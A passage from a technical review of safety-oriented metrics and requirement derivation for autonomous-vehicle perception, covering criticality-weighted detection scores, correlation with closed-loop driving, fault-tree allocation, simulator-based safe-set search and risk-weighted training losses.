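They compared SDE with intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two boxes divided by their combined volume or area. As a stand-in for collisions, they enlarged the car's outline by 80% and looked for overlaps with other objects. The average IoU was 0.903 where both the detected and true shapes overlapped the enlarged outline and 0.904 where only one did, so IoU did not distinguish the two groups. The average SDE was 11.4 cm in the first group and 16.2 cm in the second. This is good evidence that SDE captures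 relevant errors in shape, although none of these overlaps was an actual collision.

SDE can't be computed for a missed object, which has no detected boundary. Deng and colleagues therefore build SDE into average precision, counting a detection as correct if its SDE is below 20 cm. Another version also weights each object by the inverse cube of its distance. With this weighting, a simple detector called PointPillars scored higher than the more elaborate PV-RCNN (0.817 against 0.808), although its ordinary average precision was much lower (0.720 against 0.797). The distance weighting is crude, because a parked car behind the braking car counts eight times as much as the stalled vehicle ahead if it is half as far away.

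**The criticality model.** Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, take direction of travel into account. They assume that the car and the object both keep their current velocities, and calculate when and how closely they will pass. If p is the object's position relative to the car and w is its relative velocity, then

Δt = −(p · w)/‖w‖² and r = ‖p + wΔt‖

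where Δt is the time until the closest approach and r is the distance at that moment. For the stalled vehicle, r is 0 m and Δt is 3.1 s. The parked car behind is already getting farther away.

The model converts the current distance, r and Δt into three weights, which are higher for objects that are more likely to affect the car. Ceccarelli and Montecchi use the weights to calculate two scores. Safety-weighted recall falls when the detector misses critical objects, and reliability-weighted precision falls when it reports critical objects that don't exist. This separates the two kinds of error that PKL mixes. A third score, critical average precision, combines recall and precision to rank detectors. Across nine detectors on nuScenes, the best detector by the standard ranking often wasn't the best by these measures.

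**Adding severity.** A collision with a pedestrian is usually worse than one with a parked van at the same speed. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, give each object a criticality C and a severity I, both between 0 and 1, and multiply them to get a weight w. The criticality comes from the time to collision, the time and distance of the closest encounter, and a check for vehicles approaching from behind. The severity comes from statistical models of injuries. For pedestrians, these use the vehicle's speed and the pedestrian's age. The object safety score is then

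S = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …)/(16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …)

where object 0 is the worst case, object 1 is the next worst, and c is each object's criticality. The large multipliers stop many good detections from hiding one dangerous miss.

Suppose a detector finds nine of ten objects and reports no false ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.95 whichever object it missed. If the missed object has a criticality of 1 and a severity of 0.8, and the other nine each have a criticality of 0.1 and add nothing to the numerator of the fraction in the safety score, that score is 1 − 12.8/17.2, or 0.26. Gamerdinger and colleagues report that their metric identifies critical errors in the DeepAccident dataset that conventional scores don't capture. This result follows partly from the formula, because criticality rises as the time to collision shrinks, so a low score just before a crash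 doesn't establish that the metric ranks detectors correctly.

EPSM also scores lane detection together with object detection. Missing a vehicle in the next lane is more dangerous if the perception module also misplaces the lane boundary, because the car may then drift towards that vehicle.

Topan, Leung, Pavone and colleagues use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to compute a perception zone, the region in which an object is critical to safety, and judge a detector by its errors there. For the braking car, a simple zone for stationary objects in the lane would extend 50 m ahead, the distance the car needs to stop. The stalled vehicle starts outside this zone at 62 m and reaches its edge after six missed frames. The zone includes an object at 49 m but not one at 51 m, though the two situations are almost the same. Engineers would therefore need to extend the zone by at least the distance the car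 covers while perception confirms a detection.

**Avoidance effort.** Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, convert errors into the braking or steering that they would demand. If an object at range R keeps a constant speed, the car's closing speed is Δv and its reaction time is ρ, the required braking is

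a = Δv²/[2(R − Δv ρ)]

The maximum deceleration rate for a missed object is the highest value of a while the miss lasts. With the stalled vehicle 62 m away, the car must brake at 3.85 m/s². After six missed frames it must brake at 5 m/s², the most its brakes can deliver, and after ten it would need 6.25 m/s². Kaul and colleagues class anything above 6 m/s² as imminent danger.

The false speed reduction for a phantom is the average braking demand multiplied by the phantom's duration. In one recording, a phantom lasted 19 s in front of a car travelling at about 8 m/s. The braking demand never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but the false speed reduction was 7.2 m/s. The name is slightly misleading, since the car doesn't necessarily lose that much speed. The largest reported value is 200 m/s, which is faster than any road car can drive.

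A third measure gives the sideways acceleration needed to steer around an object, which helps identify cases where steering is easier than braking. For one undetected vehicle directly ahead, the braking measure reached its cap of 10 m/s², but steering around the vehicle needed only about 0.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration.

Before scoring an error, Kaul and colleagues check whether the ego vehicle and the object could collide within five seconds under assumed limits on acceleration. This check ignores lanes and road boundaries, and 98% of the missed objects passed it. About 90% of the missed cars scored as critical on nuScenes weren't in the ego vehicle's path, and their median sideways distance was more than 20 m. A stricter check, which follows a single predicted path for each vehicle, kept only 2% of the missed objects but can miss collisions that begin with a change of course. Kaul and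 colleagues conclude that the metrics are suitable for finding errors to inspect, but not for certifying safety.

The scores can also be too low. In another recording, a detector missed a vehicle ahead for about 16 s, and the required braking peaked at only 2.4 m/s². But this was an open-loop test, and the recorded car slowed and eventually stopped. If the car had relied on the detector, it would have kept going and the required braking would have risen.

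### What each metric assumes about the car

Only PKL needs a particular planner, but the alternatives have costs of their own.

| Metric | What it uses to represent driving | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| PKL | One trained neural planner | Whether a change of plan is dangerous |
| Planning-aware scores | A cost fitted to human driving | Much of the effect of a falsely reassuring forecast |
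| Support distance error | The car's recorded or intended path | The car's response to the error |
| Criticality model | Constant velocities | The route and any change of speed |
| EPSM | Simple motion and injury models | The planner's response |
| Perception zones | A model of how both vehicles can move | The route and the likelihood of a collision |
| Effort-based metrics | The braking or steering needed | Lanes, and any speed the car would have kept after a miss |

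PKL and the criticality model differ most when the route matters. Suppose another car is 30 m behind the braking car in the next lane, travelling at 30 m/s, and the lanes are 3.5 m apart. The criticality model gives a closest approach of 3.5 m in 3 s, whether or not the braking car intends to change lanes. PKL penalises missing the other car mainly if the planner gives some probability to entering its lane. PKL's score is more relevant in principle, but Guo and colleagues note that the PKL planner doesn't receive the navigation route, so it may not be able to predict which way the car will turn at a junction.

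PKL and the criticality model also differ when two stalled vehicles are one behind the other. If perception reports the nearer one, missing the farther one barely changes the plan, so PKL stays close to zero. The criticality model still gives the farther one substantial weight because it is also directly in the car's path. PKL describes the immediate effect better, but the criticality model's more cautious weighting could help if perception loses the nearer vehicle in the next frame.

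The criticality model also gives the same weights whatever the stack, so different companies can compare results. To compare results using PKL, they would have to agree on a planner and keep it fixed, even as their own planners improved. Driving tests are still needed to determine which metric predicts collisions better.

### Do these metrics predict safer driving?

*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* is the most direct test of planner-centric metrics. It trained eight lidar detector architectures and saved each after 36 and 72 hours, giving 16 detectors. It then tested each detector on 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense traffic in the CARLA simulator. The rest of the driving stack, including a neural planner called PlanT, stayed the same, and the simulator gave the car the correct lane and traffic-light information.

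To compute the planner-centric metrics, the study ran the planner on the true objects and on the detected ones, and measured the distance between the two planned paths. It then correlated each offline metric with the driving score and the number of collisions. The table gives the absolute value of each correlation.

| Metric | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
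| nuScenes detection score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average distance between plans | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision adjusted for heading | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Final distance between plans | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The average distance between plans predicted both driving score and collisions less well than ordinary average precision did. It predicted driving score better than the heading-adjusted score did, but not collisions. This counts against the planner-centric approach, because the metric had the advantage of using the same planner that drove the car.

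But one simple form of consequence weighting predicted collisions better than a comparison of complete plans did. Weighting average precision by the inverse of each object's distance raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955, the highest in the study. The correlation with driving score fell, because the weighting favours cautious cars that complete less of the route.

One explanation is that a distance between plans doesn't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. Moving 1 m sideways in a wide empty lane counts the same as stopping 1 m too late. Averaging over every frame then adds many small, harmless differences to the few that cause collisions. The study didn't test PKL, which compares probabilities instead of distances and might have produced different correlations.

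With 16 independent detectors, a correlation of 0.784 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.92, and one of 0.852 would have an interval of 0.62 to 0.95. The detectors come in pairs with the same architecture, so they aren't fully independent. The ranking of the metrics on driving score could easily change in another sample, though the gap on collisions is larger. The results also depend on the planner, PlanT. A planner that relied more on heading or speed could make different detector errors important.

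Correlations also look strong when the sample includes half-trained detectors, because almost any sensible metric can separate a poor detector from a good one. Guo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.93 between PKL and average precision across all the nuScenes submissions, but only 0.47 among the competitive detectors. The overall correlation is least informative when engineers are deciding between good detectors, which is when the choice of metric matters most.

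### What the comparison of planners adds

Wang and colleagues studied scores for complete driving systems, which avoids the question of which planner to use. The NAVSIM score, which tracked closed-loop driving far better than displacement did (a rank correlation of 0.90), combines its parts as follows:

score = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP)/12

NC measures how well the car avoids at-fault collisions, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, TTC its time to collision, C its comfort and EP its progress along the route. A low NC or DAC reduces the whole score, however well the system does on the other metrics.

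The collision score had a correlation of only 0.45 with driving score. Progress had the strongest correlation of any single part, at 0.83, followed by staying on the drivable area at 0.71 and time to collision at 0.59. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for collisions, which left little variation to correlate with driving score, while progress ranged from 78.7 to 91.3. The closed-loop driving score also rewards completing the route, which favours progress as a predictor. These correlations therefore don't show that avoiding collisions matters less than making progress, and a correlation with the number of closed-loop collisions could be quite different.

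With eight systems, a correlation of 0.45 has a rough 95% interval from −0.4 to 0.9. Eight systems are also too few to show which formula is best. Wang and colleagues still got a correlation of 0.90 after dropping time to collision and comfort, and they got the same value by adding the scores for drivable area and progress. This last formula would be a poor guide for design because it has no collision term, so a developer could raise the score while making the car hit more vehicles.

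Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's modest closed-loop ranking, despite its excellent safety scores, to penalties for driving too slowly. This explanation is doubtful because, by their description, the test protocol behind these results reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. Repeated runs of the same system can also differ by about 5 points in driving score, similar to the gap between SafeDrive and the system ranked just below it.

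The contrast between NAVSIM and displacement metrics suggests a way to improve planner-centric metrics for perception. PKL compares a plan made from detected objects with one made from the true objects, whereas NAVSIM checks the plan against what was really on the road. Engineers could apply NAVSIM's approach to a detector by running the planner on the detected objects, then checking whether the resulting path would hit any of the true ones. The score would then drop only a little for an unnecessary 1 m shift in an empty lane, but a lot for failing to brake for the stalled vehicle. It would still depend on the planner, and recorded traffic wouldn't react to the car.

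### What a metric must show before it guides design

Engineers can already use these metrics to find errors worth inspecting, since a wrongly flagged scene wastes only some of their time. A metric should meet a higher standard when engineers use it to choose a detector for a car or to train a module, because the module will then improve at whatever raises its score.

A safety metric should predict collisions or lost margin in closed-loop tests better than average precision with a simple distance weighting does. That baseline is easy to compute and hard to beat, since its correlation with collisions is 0.955. Tests of the metric should compare detectors of similar quality, because those are the ones engineers have to choose between. They should also use a range of confidence thresholds and several planners, including some that were not used to build the metric.

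Correlation across existing detectors isn't enough, because a better detector tends to do better on every metric. A more informative experiment would change the errors directly. Suppose two versions of a detector each miss 1% of frames. The first version's misses are scattered among parked cars behind the braking car, while the second version's come in runs of seven frames when a stalled vehicle appears ahead. Their average precision could be almost identical, but only the second version causes crashes. A useful metric should give them very different scores. Engineers could then retrain the second version to improve its score and check that collisions fall without a rise in unnecessary braking.

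Misses and phantoms should also have separate scores, at least until someone decides how to trade them off, because a single score would hide the choice between fewer phantoms and fewer dangerous misses. In Kaul and colleagues' results for cars on nuScenes, the detector BEVFusion had a total false speed reduction of 4,723 m/s, against 60,242 m/s for AB3DMOT. But its total for missed cars was higher, at 9,766 m/s² against 7,550 m/s². All the detectors used the same confidence threshold, which may suit some better than others, so neither total shows which detector is safer.

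Even a metric that passed all these tests would only rank modules. The best detector could still too often miss the stalled vehicle for seven frames. To decide whether it is good enough, engineers need to know how many such misses the rest of the car can tolerate.

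## Deriving a module's requirements from a system safety target

An engineer who has measured a detector's errors can simulate the car and count the crashes. Setting a requirement means working in the opposite direction, from a limit on the system's failure probability to every level of module performance that respects it. If η stands for the module's performance figures, such as its detection rate and range, and γ is the limit, the engineer is looking for the safe set:

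I = {η : P_fail(η) < γ}

The module requirement is that η lies in this set. The requirement usually allows different combinations of figures, since a better value for one can make up for a worse value for another. It holds only for the planner, controller and brakes that the engineer assumed when calculating P_fail.

### Seven chances to report the stalled vehicle

Between the first sighting at 62 m and the last safe moment to brake at 50 m, perception has seven chances to report the stalled vehicle, one every 2 m. Suppose the limit for missing all seven is one encounter in a million. If perception detects the vehicle with probability p in each frame and the misses are independent, then

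(1 − p)⁷ < 10⁻⁶, so p > 1 − 10^(−6/7) ≈ 0.861

A detector could therefore miss more than one frame in eight and still be good enough. But if the misses always occur together, a detector that misses the first frame also misses the other six. The seven frames then give the detector only one chance at detection, so p must be above 0.999999.

The distance at which the vehicle comes into view also changes the requirement, though only if the misses are at least partly independent.

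| Vehicle comes into view at | Chances to report it | Detection rate needed, independent misses | Detection rate needed, misses always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1 | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |
| 56 m | 4 | 96.8% | 99.9999% |
| 62 m | 7 | 86.1% | 99.9999% |
| 70 m | 11 | 71.5% | 99.9999% |

Most detectors probably fall between the two extremes. Suppose one misses the first frame in 1% of encounters, and after each miss it has a probability r of missing the next frame too. It misses all seven frames with probability 0.01 × r⁶, which is below one in a million only if r is below about 0.215. If r is 0.9, it misses all seven in about one encounter in 190. A useful requirement for this car must therefore include both a detection rate and a limit on how strongly misses cluster.

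### Dividing a system target among modules

The limit of one in a million is perception's share of a target for the whole car. Safety engineers have long divided system targets this way, and Dong, Huang and colleagues adapt their methods to learned modules in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*.

The derivation starts with a hazard and operability study, in which a team of specialists goes through the system's intended behaviour and asks what would happen with too much, too little or none of it. The team links each cause to its consequences and then builds a fault tree. The tree has a violation of a safety requirement at the top, failures of individual components at the bottom, and logic gates in between that describe how the failures combine. Engineers can use the tree to calculate the system's failure probability from the components'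 probabilities, or start with a tolerable probability at the top and look for a practical way to divide it among the components.

For the braking car, suppose the target is fewer than two collisions per million encounters with a stalled vehicle. A collision happens if perception reports the vehicle too late, the planner responds too late, or the brakes are too weak. This is an "or" gate, so the collision probability is at most the sum of the three failure probabilities, even if the failures are related. Engineers could allow perception one failure per million encounters and the planner and brakes half a failure each.

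A backup sensor introduces an "and" gate, because both sensors have to fail. If a radar misses the stalled vehicle in one encounter in 1,000, independently of the camera, then the camera is also allowed to miss it in one in 1,000. If frames are independent, the camera's required detection rate falls from 86.1% to 62.7%. If the same conditions make both sensors fail, multiplying their failure probabilities underestimates how often they fail together.

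The safety target at the top of the fault tree has to come from outside the tree. Dong and colleagues suggest taking it from established regulatory principles, such as requiring the system to be at least as safe overall as a human or a system without machine learning.

For the learned component at the bottom, they use the probability of misclassification per random input:

λ = ∫ 1{x is misclassified} Op(x) dx

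Op(x) is the operational profile, the probability density of meeting input x in use. The indicator is 1 for a misclassified input and 0 otherwise, though Dong and colleagues note that only misclassifications that affect safety should count. Weighting by use improves on test-set accuracy, since night driving may be far more common on the road than in a detector's test set. But the definition treats successive inputs as independent, so λ has the same weakness as any other per-frame average when misses cluster.

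### Searching for the safe set with a simulator

The seven-frame formula works because the example is simple. Most systems have no such formula. In *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023) instead estimate the safe set by running a simulator of the whole system.

They develop the method on a camera-controlled pendulum like the one in Corso and colleagues' example. Here, perception estimates the pendulum's angular velocity as well as its angle, and η contains the standard deviations of the errors in these two estimates. A simulated episode counts as a failure if the pendulum ever leans 45° or more, and the limit γ is 0.1. The obvious approach is to try every combination on a grid. With 21 values for each standard deviation, that means 441 combinations, or 4.41 million episodes at 10,000 per combination.

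Katz and colleagues replace the full grid search with a loop:

1. Simulate one combination.
2. Use the result to update a probability distribution over P_fail for each combination.
3. Choose the combination to simulate next, favouring those that could enlarge the safe set or about which little is known.
4. When the budget runs out, accept every combination for which P_fail is below γ with at least 95% probability.

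The second step needs a statistical model, and the paper compares three. A Gaussian process treats P_fail as an unknown smooth function, so each result also provides information about similar combinations. However, it requires a fixed batch of episodes at every combination it tries, even where a few would be enough. Threshold bandits run one episode at a time and estimate each combination's success probability separately, so results from one combination provide no information about the others. After s successes and f failures at a combination, its success probability has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, and the search can move on as soon as the evidence is sufficient. These two models each identified most of the safe set in about 5,000 episodes, roughly 0.1% of the number in the full grid search.

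Katz and colleagues propose "smoothing bandits", which also run one episode at a time but share results between neighbouring combinations. Ten successes at one combination might count as eight at the next and as fewer further away. The method found most of the safe set in 500 episodes. Without sharing, a combination needs at least 28 successes in a row before the rule accepts it, so 500 episodes could establish at most 17 of the 441 combinations as safe.

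Results borrowed from neighbouring combinations can also mislead, especially near the edge of the safe set, where an unsafe combination has safe neighbours. After 2,000 episodes, the estimated safe set included two unsafe combinations. Katz and colleagues therefore have the method learn how widely to share results at each combination. It favours distances at which neighbours' results correctly predict the combination's own results, which reduces sharing where P_fail changes quickly.

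Their larger test case is an aircraft that uses cameras to detect and avoid other aircraft. Here, η has three parts. Two define a straight line for how detection probability falls with distance, and the third is the horizontal field of view, from 30° to 100°. The grid has 21 × 21 × 8 = 3,528 combinations, and the limit is a 30% chance of a near mid-air collision in a simulated encounter. Katz and colleagues represented each of two real detection networks with a line that never exceeded the network's detection probability. As intended, the simplified detectors defined by these lines led to more near collisions than the real networks in 200 test encounters.

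Smoothing bandits again needed the fewest episodes, and at least 95% of the combinations they accepted were safe. The Gaussian process missed much of the safe set with 100 episodes per combination. It did better with 5,000, but the search became much slower. A designer can use the estimated safe set to decide, for example, whether a cheaper camera with a narrower view is acceptable if it detects aircraft from farther away.

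Limits of 10% and 30% are useful for comparing algorithms but far too high for a real vehicle. With a limit of one in a million and no sharing, the same 95% rule would require about 3 million consecutive successful episodes for each combination. Sharing reduces the total, but these experiments do not show that it remains accurate for such rare failures.

The safe set also depends on how perception errors are simulated. In the pendulum example, the errors are independent of each other, normally distributed and zero on average. A real network's errors could have the same standard deviations but persist from frame to frame. The network would then appear to meet the requirement, but the pendulum would fall more often than the simulation predicted.

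### From a confusion matrix to a required detection rate

Engineers can avoid repeated simulation if they can describe the car's behaviour with a small probabilistic model. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a thesis chapter that draws on work by Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, builds such a model from a confusion matrix. The matrix shows how often a detector reports each class of object for each true class, including "nothing there" as a class.

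In the chapter's example, a car approaches a crosswalk in steps of 1 m. It must stop just before the crosswalk if a pedestrian is waiting, and must not stop otherwise. The reported class determines the car's next speed, so the percentages in the confusion matrix become probabilities of moving from one position and speed to another. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. The requirement is a formula in linear temporal logic, a language for true-or-false statements about sequences of events. Standard software calculates the probability that the chain satisfies this formula.

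Badithela and colleagues tested this with a lidar detector, PointPillars, on nuScenes. Their counts imply that it correctly reported about 63% of pedestrians. For vehicles and other obstacles, the rate was 90% within 10 m but only 62% between 41 and 50 m. If the braking car's detector reported the stalled vehicle in 62% of frames, it would miss the vehicle in all seven frames in about one encounter in 900, even if the misses were independent. An average over all the obstacles in a city may understate how well the detector detects an unobstructed vehicle in its own lane. nuScenes also has no labels beyond 50 m, so it can't provide the rate for the 62 to 50 m stretch that the braking car depends on.

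The standard matrix counts every object, but a planner facing a group of pedestrians may only need a report that someone is there. Badithela and colleagues therefore also score statements such as "there is a pedestrian" for a whole area. The score depends on the size of that area. When they scored whole rings around the car, the detector was right in 72% of cases within 10 m where pedestrians were the only objects present. Detecting one pedestrian behind the car counted as right even if the detector missed another in front. When they divided the rings into patches about as wide as a car, the figure fell to 65%.

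The analysis also shows that detecting more pedestrians doesn't always help the car meet the whole requirement. A detector that reports pedestrians more readily makes the car stop more often at empty crosswalks, which the requirement also forbids.

To solve the inverse problem, Badithela and colleagues first find a lower limit on the probability P of correct behaviour at a crosswalk with a pedestrian, given the detection rate TP. They sample many possible confusion matrices and fit a straight line underneath the results:

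P ≥ 1.58 TP − 0.622, for TP of at least 0.6

They then choose a system target that depends on the distance d to the crosswalk, P ≥ 0.99(1 − 0.1d), for distances between 1 and 10 units. Combining the two gives

TP ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d

together with the minimum of 0.6. (In the language of contracts, the operation that removes the controller's part from the system's is the quotient.) At a distance of 1 unit, the detector must recognise about 96% of pedestrians. At 5 units it needs only about 70%, largely because the target itself has fallen to 49.5%. The target is an illustration, since no one would accept a car that stops for half of all pedestrians.

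The model assumes that the scene is static, that the car locates objects perfectly, and that each frame's report is drawn independently from the matrix. It doesn't include tracking, which would let the car remember a pedestrian it had already detected, so it can underestimate safety. It can also overestimate safety, because it leaves out any tendency for misses to cluster. The calculated probabilities were well below the 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁹ that safety-critical systems often require. In a separate test with artificial matrices, the probabilities came close to 1 only when the detection rate exceeded 99%.

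### Finding the weakest assumption that keeps the system safe

Average error rates don't show which errors the system can survive. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues remove perception from the system, allow arbitrarily wrong outputs in its place, and calculate which sequences of outputs would still keep the system safe. The set of all these sequences is the weakest assumption about perception that guarantees safety, because any looser condition would allow a sequence that could lead to failure.

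Their algorithm requires a model of the controller and the vehicle with a finite number of states. It has four main steps:

1. Add an error state that the model enters whenever it violates the safety requirement.
2. Hide everything except the signals of interest, such as perception's estimates.
3. Merge the states that the same sequence of signals could lead to. If any of them is the error state, treat the whole group as an error.
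4. Allow any signal in situations that never arise, then delete the error state and every transition into it.

Păsăreanu and colleagues apply this to TaxiNet, a neural network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35° of the correct heading. The simplest version of the model has three ranges of position, three of heading and three commands: left, right and straight on.

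Suppose the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and pointing further right. Only three estimates are safe, because they make the controller turn left: the correct one and two wrong ones, "in the middle, pointing right" and "on the right, pointing straight". If the aircraft is on the right but pointing straight, six of the nine possible estimates are safe, because only a right turn leads to an error. An ordinary accuracy score would count five of those six as mistakes.

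The same reasoning applies to the braking car. If the planner brakes after a single report and keeps braking, the weakest sufficient assumption is that perception detects the stalled vehicle in at least one of the seven frames. If engineers make the planner wait for two consecutive reports so that it brakes less often for phantoms, perception must produce two consecutive detections by the frame at 50 m. With independent misses and the same limit of one in a million, the required detection rate per frame rises from 86.1% to about 99.0%, so changing the planner can make a previously adequate perception module inadequate.

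The simplest TaxiNet assumption has 7 states, while the model of the controller and aircraft has 99. When position is divided into 101 ranges, the assumption has 301 states and the model has 92,709, and the calculation takes 82 seconds. Checking that the network always satisfies the assumption is much harder, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof infeasible. They propose using the individual rules for testing and training, and the whole assumption as a monitor that checks the network's estimates while the aircraft is moving.

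In the model, the monitor guarantees safety by interrupting the system. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's error rates on 11,108 images and used them to calculate how often interruptions would occur. As the operating time increased, the probability of at least one interruption approached 1 for both networks they tried, though more slowly for the more accurate one. Such a monitor may be acceptable for an aircraft that can stop on a taxiway, but it would be less useful for a car on a motorway. The guarantee also depends on a simplified model of motion in which the aircraft moves between a few broad positions.

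### Requirements on a module's uncertainty

Some modules output an uncertainty estimate with each detection or prediction. The planner can then leave more room when the uncertainty is high, so the car may avoid a crash despite a large error if the reported uncertainty was also high. The module's requirement therefore has to cover how the reported uncertainty relates to the actual error.

Deglurkar and colleagues derive one from the system target P(C(u) > c) < α. They let l describe the uncertainty and error together, for example "low uncertainty, large error", and let z be the type of traffic situation. The target becomes

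Σ_z Σ_l P(C(u) > c | l, z) P(l | z) P(z) < α

The first factor is the probability of an unacceptable cost given l and z, so it measures how well the later modules handle them. P(z) measures how common each situation is. Engineers estimate both from data, and the inequality then limits P(l | z), which describes the module itself.

Suppose a detector is either well calibrated or overconfident in each encounter, and the system fails in 0.1% of encounters where it is well calibrated and 5% where it is overconfident. If the maximum allowed failure rate α is 0.5%, the detector may be overconfident in at most about 8% of encounters. If a better tracker reduces the failure rate in overconfident encounters from 5% to 1%, that limit rises to about 44%.

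Deglurkar and colleagues found this kind of effect in a system that warns landing pilots about vehicles on the runway. A detector gives each object it finds a confidence score, and a tracker uses the scores to estimate whether the object exists. Here l is the calibration error, the gap between the detector's confidence and how often it is right. The simplest tracker used each score directly, and its failure rate rose most steeply with the calibration error. Two others used the average and spread of recent scores and could tolerate a less reliable detector. The exact failure rates are uncertain because the data covered only 12 landing scenarios.

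The other case study is a driving system that forecasts the path of the nearest vehicle, tested on 12,452 examples from nuScenes. One planner keeps farther away as the forecast becomes more uncertain. Higher uncertainty lowered the failure rate when the cost function measured only the distance to other road users, but raised it when the cost function also included progress and lane-keeping. Under the first cost function, a forecaster that always reported high uncertainty could therefore help to meet the requirement, though the car would drive badly. A second planner responded to uncertainty by staying closer to the centre of its lane, and it did best when uncertainty was about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

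Using uncertainty doesn't automatically make a system more robust. Deglurkar and colleagues brightened and darkened the runway images and estimated the range of changes over which the average miss rate stayed below 0.45. A tracker that ignored the confidence scores met this limit over 93% of the range. The three trackers that used the scores met it over 82%, 77% and 22%.

The main limitation is that the analysis assumes deterministic modules that don't change over time, and treats each pass through the stack as a separate, open-loop decision. Engineers can include past observations in the input, but the inequality doesn't describe how one decision changes the next observation. For the braking car, it could give an upper bound on how often a single frame leads to a bad plan. To show that the same miss is harmless at 62 m but causes a crash at 50 m, engineers would have to include the distance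 in z and work out separately how the misses add up.

### Where practice falls short

Few developers can yet work all the way from a system safety target to a tested module. The National Academies found that machine-learning researchers mostly evaluate components, usually only for accuracy on each component's own task, and that engineers' methods for testing complete systems have major gaps. Formal verification can't fill these gaps for modern perception. Its standard benchmarks use small images, and according to the report, current methods are orders of magnitude behind the perception models now in use.

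The National Academies also call for datasets that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. Developers would then have to keep the risk below a tolerable level across a range of possible scenario frequencies. This would make allocated targets more dependable, because a limit per encounter is derived from an estimate of how many encounters there will be. If stalled vehicles are ten times as common as engineers assumed, a detector that meets its limit of one in a million will cause ten times as many collisions as planned.

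Showing that a module meets its requirement can be harder than deriving the requirement. If misses are independent, 21 separate frames without a miss support a detection rate of at least 86.1% with 95% confidence. If engineers make no assumption about how misses cluster, they have to count whole encounters, and need about 3 million without a failure to support a failure rate of at most one in a million encounters. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each met one stalled vehicle a day would take more than eight years to record that many encounters.

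## Training perception on the risk its errors cause

When a detector falls short of its requirement, engineers usually retrain it, but retraining with a standard loss may remove harmless errors and leave the dangerous ones. Corso and colleagues' pendulum example showed that errors of equal size can have very different effects. To account for this in training, they first calculate a risk function, which gives the expected or near-worst-case future cost of making a given error in a given state. They then add it to the loss as an extra term and use it to guide which training examples to collect.

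### Perception errors as actions

The calculation uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. It has states, actions, a cost, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The actions are normally control commands. Here the action is the perception error ε, and the controller g becomes part of the environment. In the true state s, the controller receives the estimate s + ε, and the system moves to state s′ with probability

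T(s′ | s, g(s + ε))

An error model π(ε | s) gives the probability of each error in each state. Engineers can fit it to an existing detector or base it on experience. To find the risk of one error, they assume that error occurs now, let all later errors follow the model, and add up the future costs. This step needs no images because the error model replaces both the camera and the network.

In the braking car example, a collision has a penalty of 1 and any other outcome has a penalty of 0. The planner starts braking the first time perception reports the stalled vehicle, and keeps braking. The error model assumes that perception misses the vehicle in 20% of frames, independently from frame to frame. The table gives the average future penalty if perception hasn't yet reported the vehicle.

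| Distance | Cost if perception detects it now | Cost if perception misses it now | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 m | 0 | 0.000064 | 0.000064 |
| 56 m | 0 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 52 m | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 50 m | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 48 m | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A miss at 62 m causes a collision only if perception also misses the next six frames, which has a probability of 0.2⁶. A miss at 50 m always causes one. At 48 m the car will crash with or without a detection, so detection makes no difference under this measure of risk.

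Clustered misses again change the risk. If each miss had a 90% chance of being followed by another, the risk from a miss at 62 m would be 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Corso and colleagues assume that errors depend only on the current state, and acknowledge that this limits the method for perception modules that filter their estimates over time. Engineers could add "missed in the last frame" to the state, but this would make the calculation larger.

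### Conditional value at risk

An average can hide rare disasters, and the error model won't exactly match a network that engineers haven't trained yet. Corso and colleagues therefore allow a more cautious measure, the conditional value at risk (CVaR). For a cost X with a continuous distribution,

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≥ VaR_α(X)]

where VaR_α(X), the value at risk, is the lowest cost that X stays at or below with probability α. CVaR is therefore the mean of the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. At α = 0.9 it averages the worst 10%. (One sentence in the paper describes it as the mean of the worst α share, which contradicts the paper's own equations.) At α = 0 it equals the ordinary average, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the worst possible cost.

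The risk function is then

ρ(s, ε) = CVaR_α[Z(s, ε)]

where Z(s, ε) is the total future cost of making error ε in state s. At α = 0.999, the risk of missing the stalled vehicle at 62 m rises from 0.000064 to 0.064, because all the collisions fall within the worst 0.1% of outcomes.

To calculate ρ, Corso and colleagues work backwards from the last time step and store a distribution of costs, instead of a single average, for each state and error. For the pendulum, they used 41 values each for the angle and angular velocity, 20 time steps and 50 possible costs. The calculation took under a minute on one processor, and the stored distributions give the risk for any α with little further work. But as with Hamilton-Jacobi value functions, a grid for a busy junction would be too large, so engineers would need an approximation.

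### Changing the loss and the data

The new loss adds the risk of the network's current error to its ordinary loss L:

L_R(s, ŝ) = L(s, ŝ) + λρ(s, ŝ − s)

Here ŝ is the network's estimate, and λ sets the weight of the risk term. The ordinary loss drives every error towards zero. The risk term affects which errors remain when the network can't remove them all. For the braking car, it favours slightly underestimating the distance to the stalled vehicle rather than slightly overestimating it.

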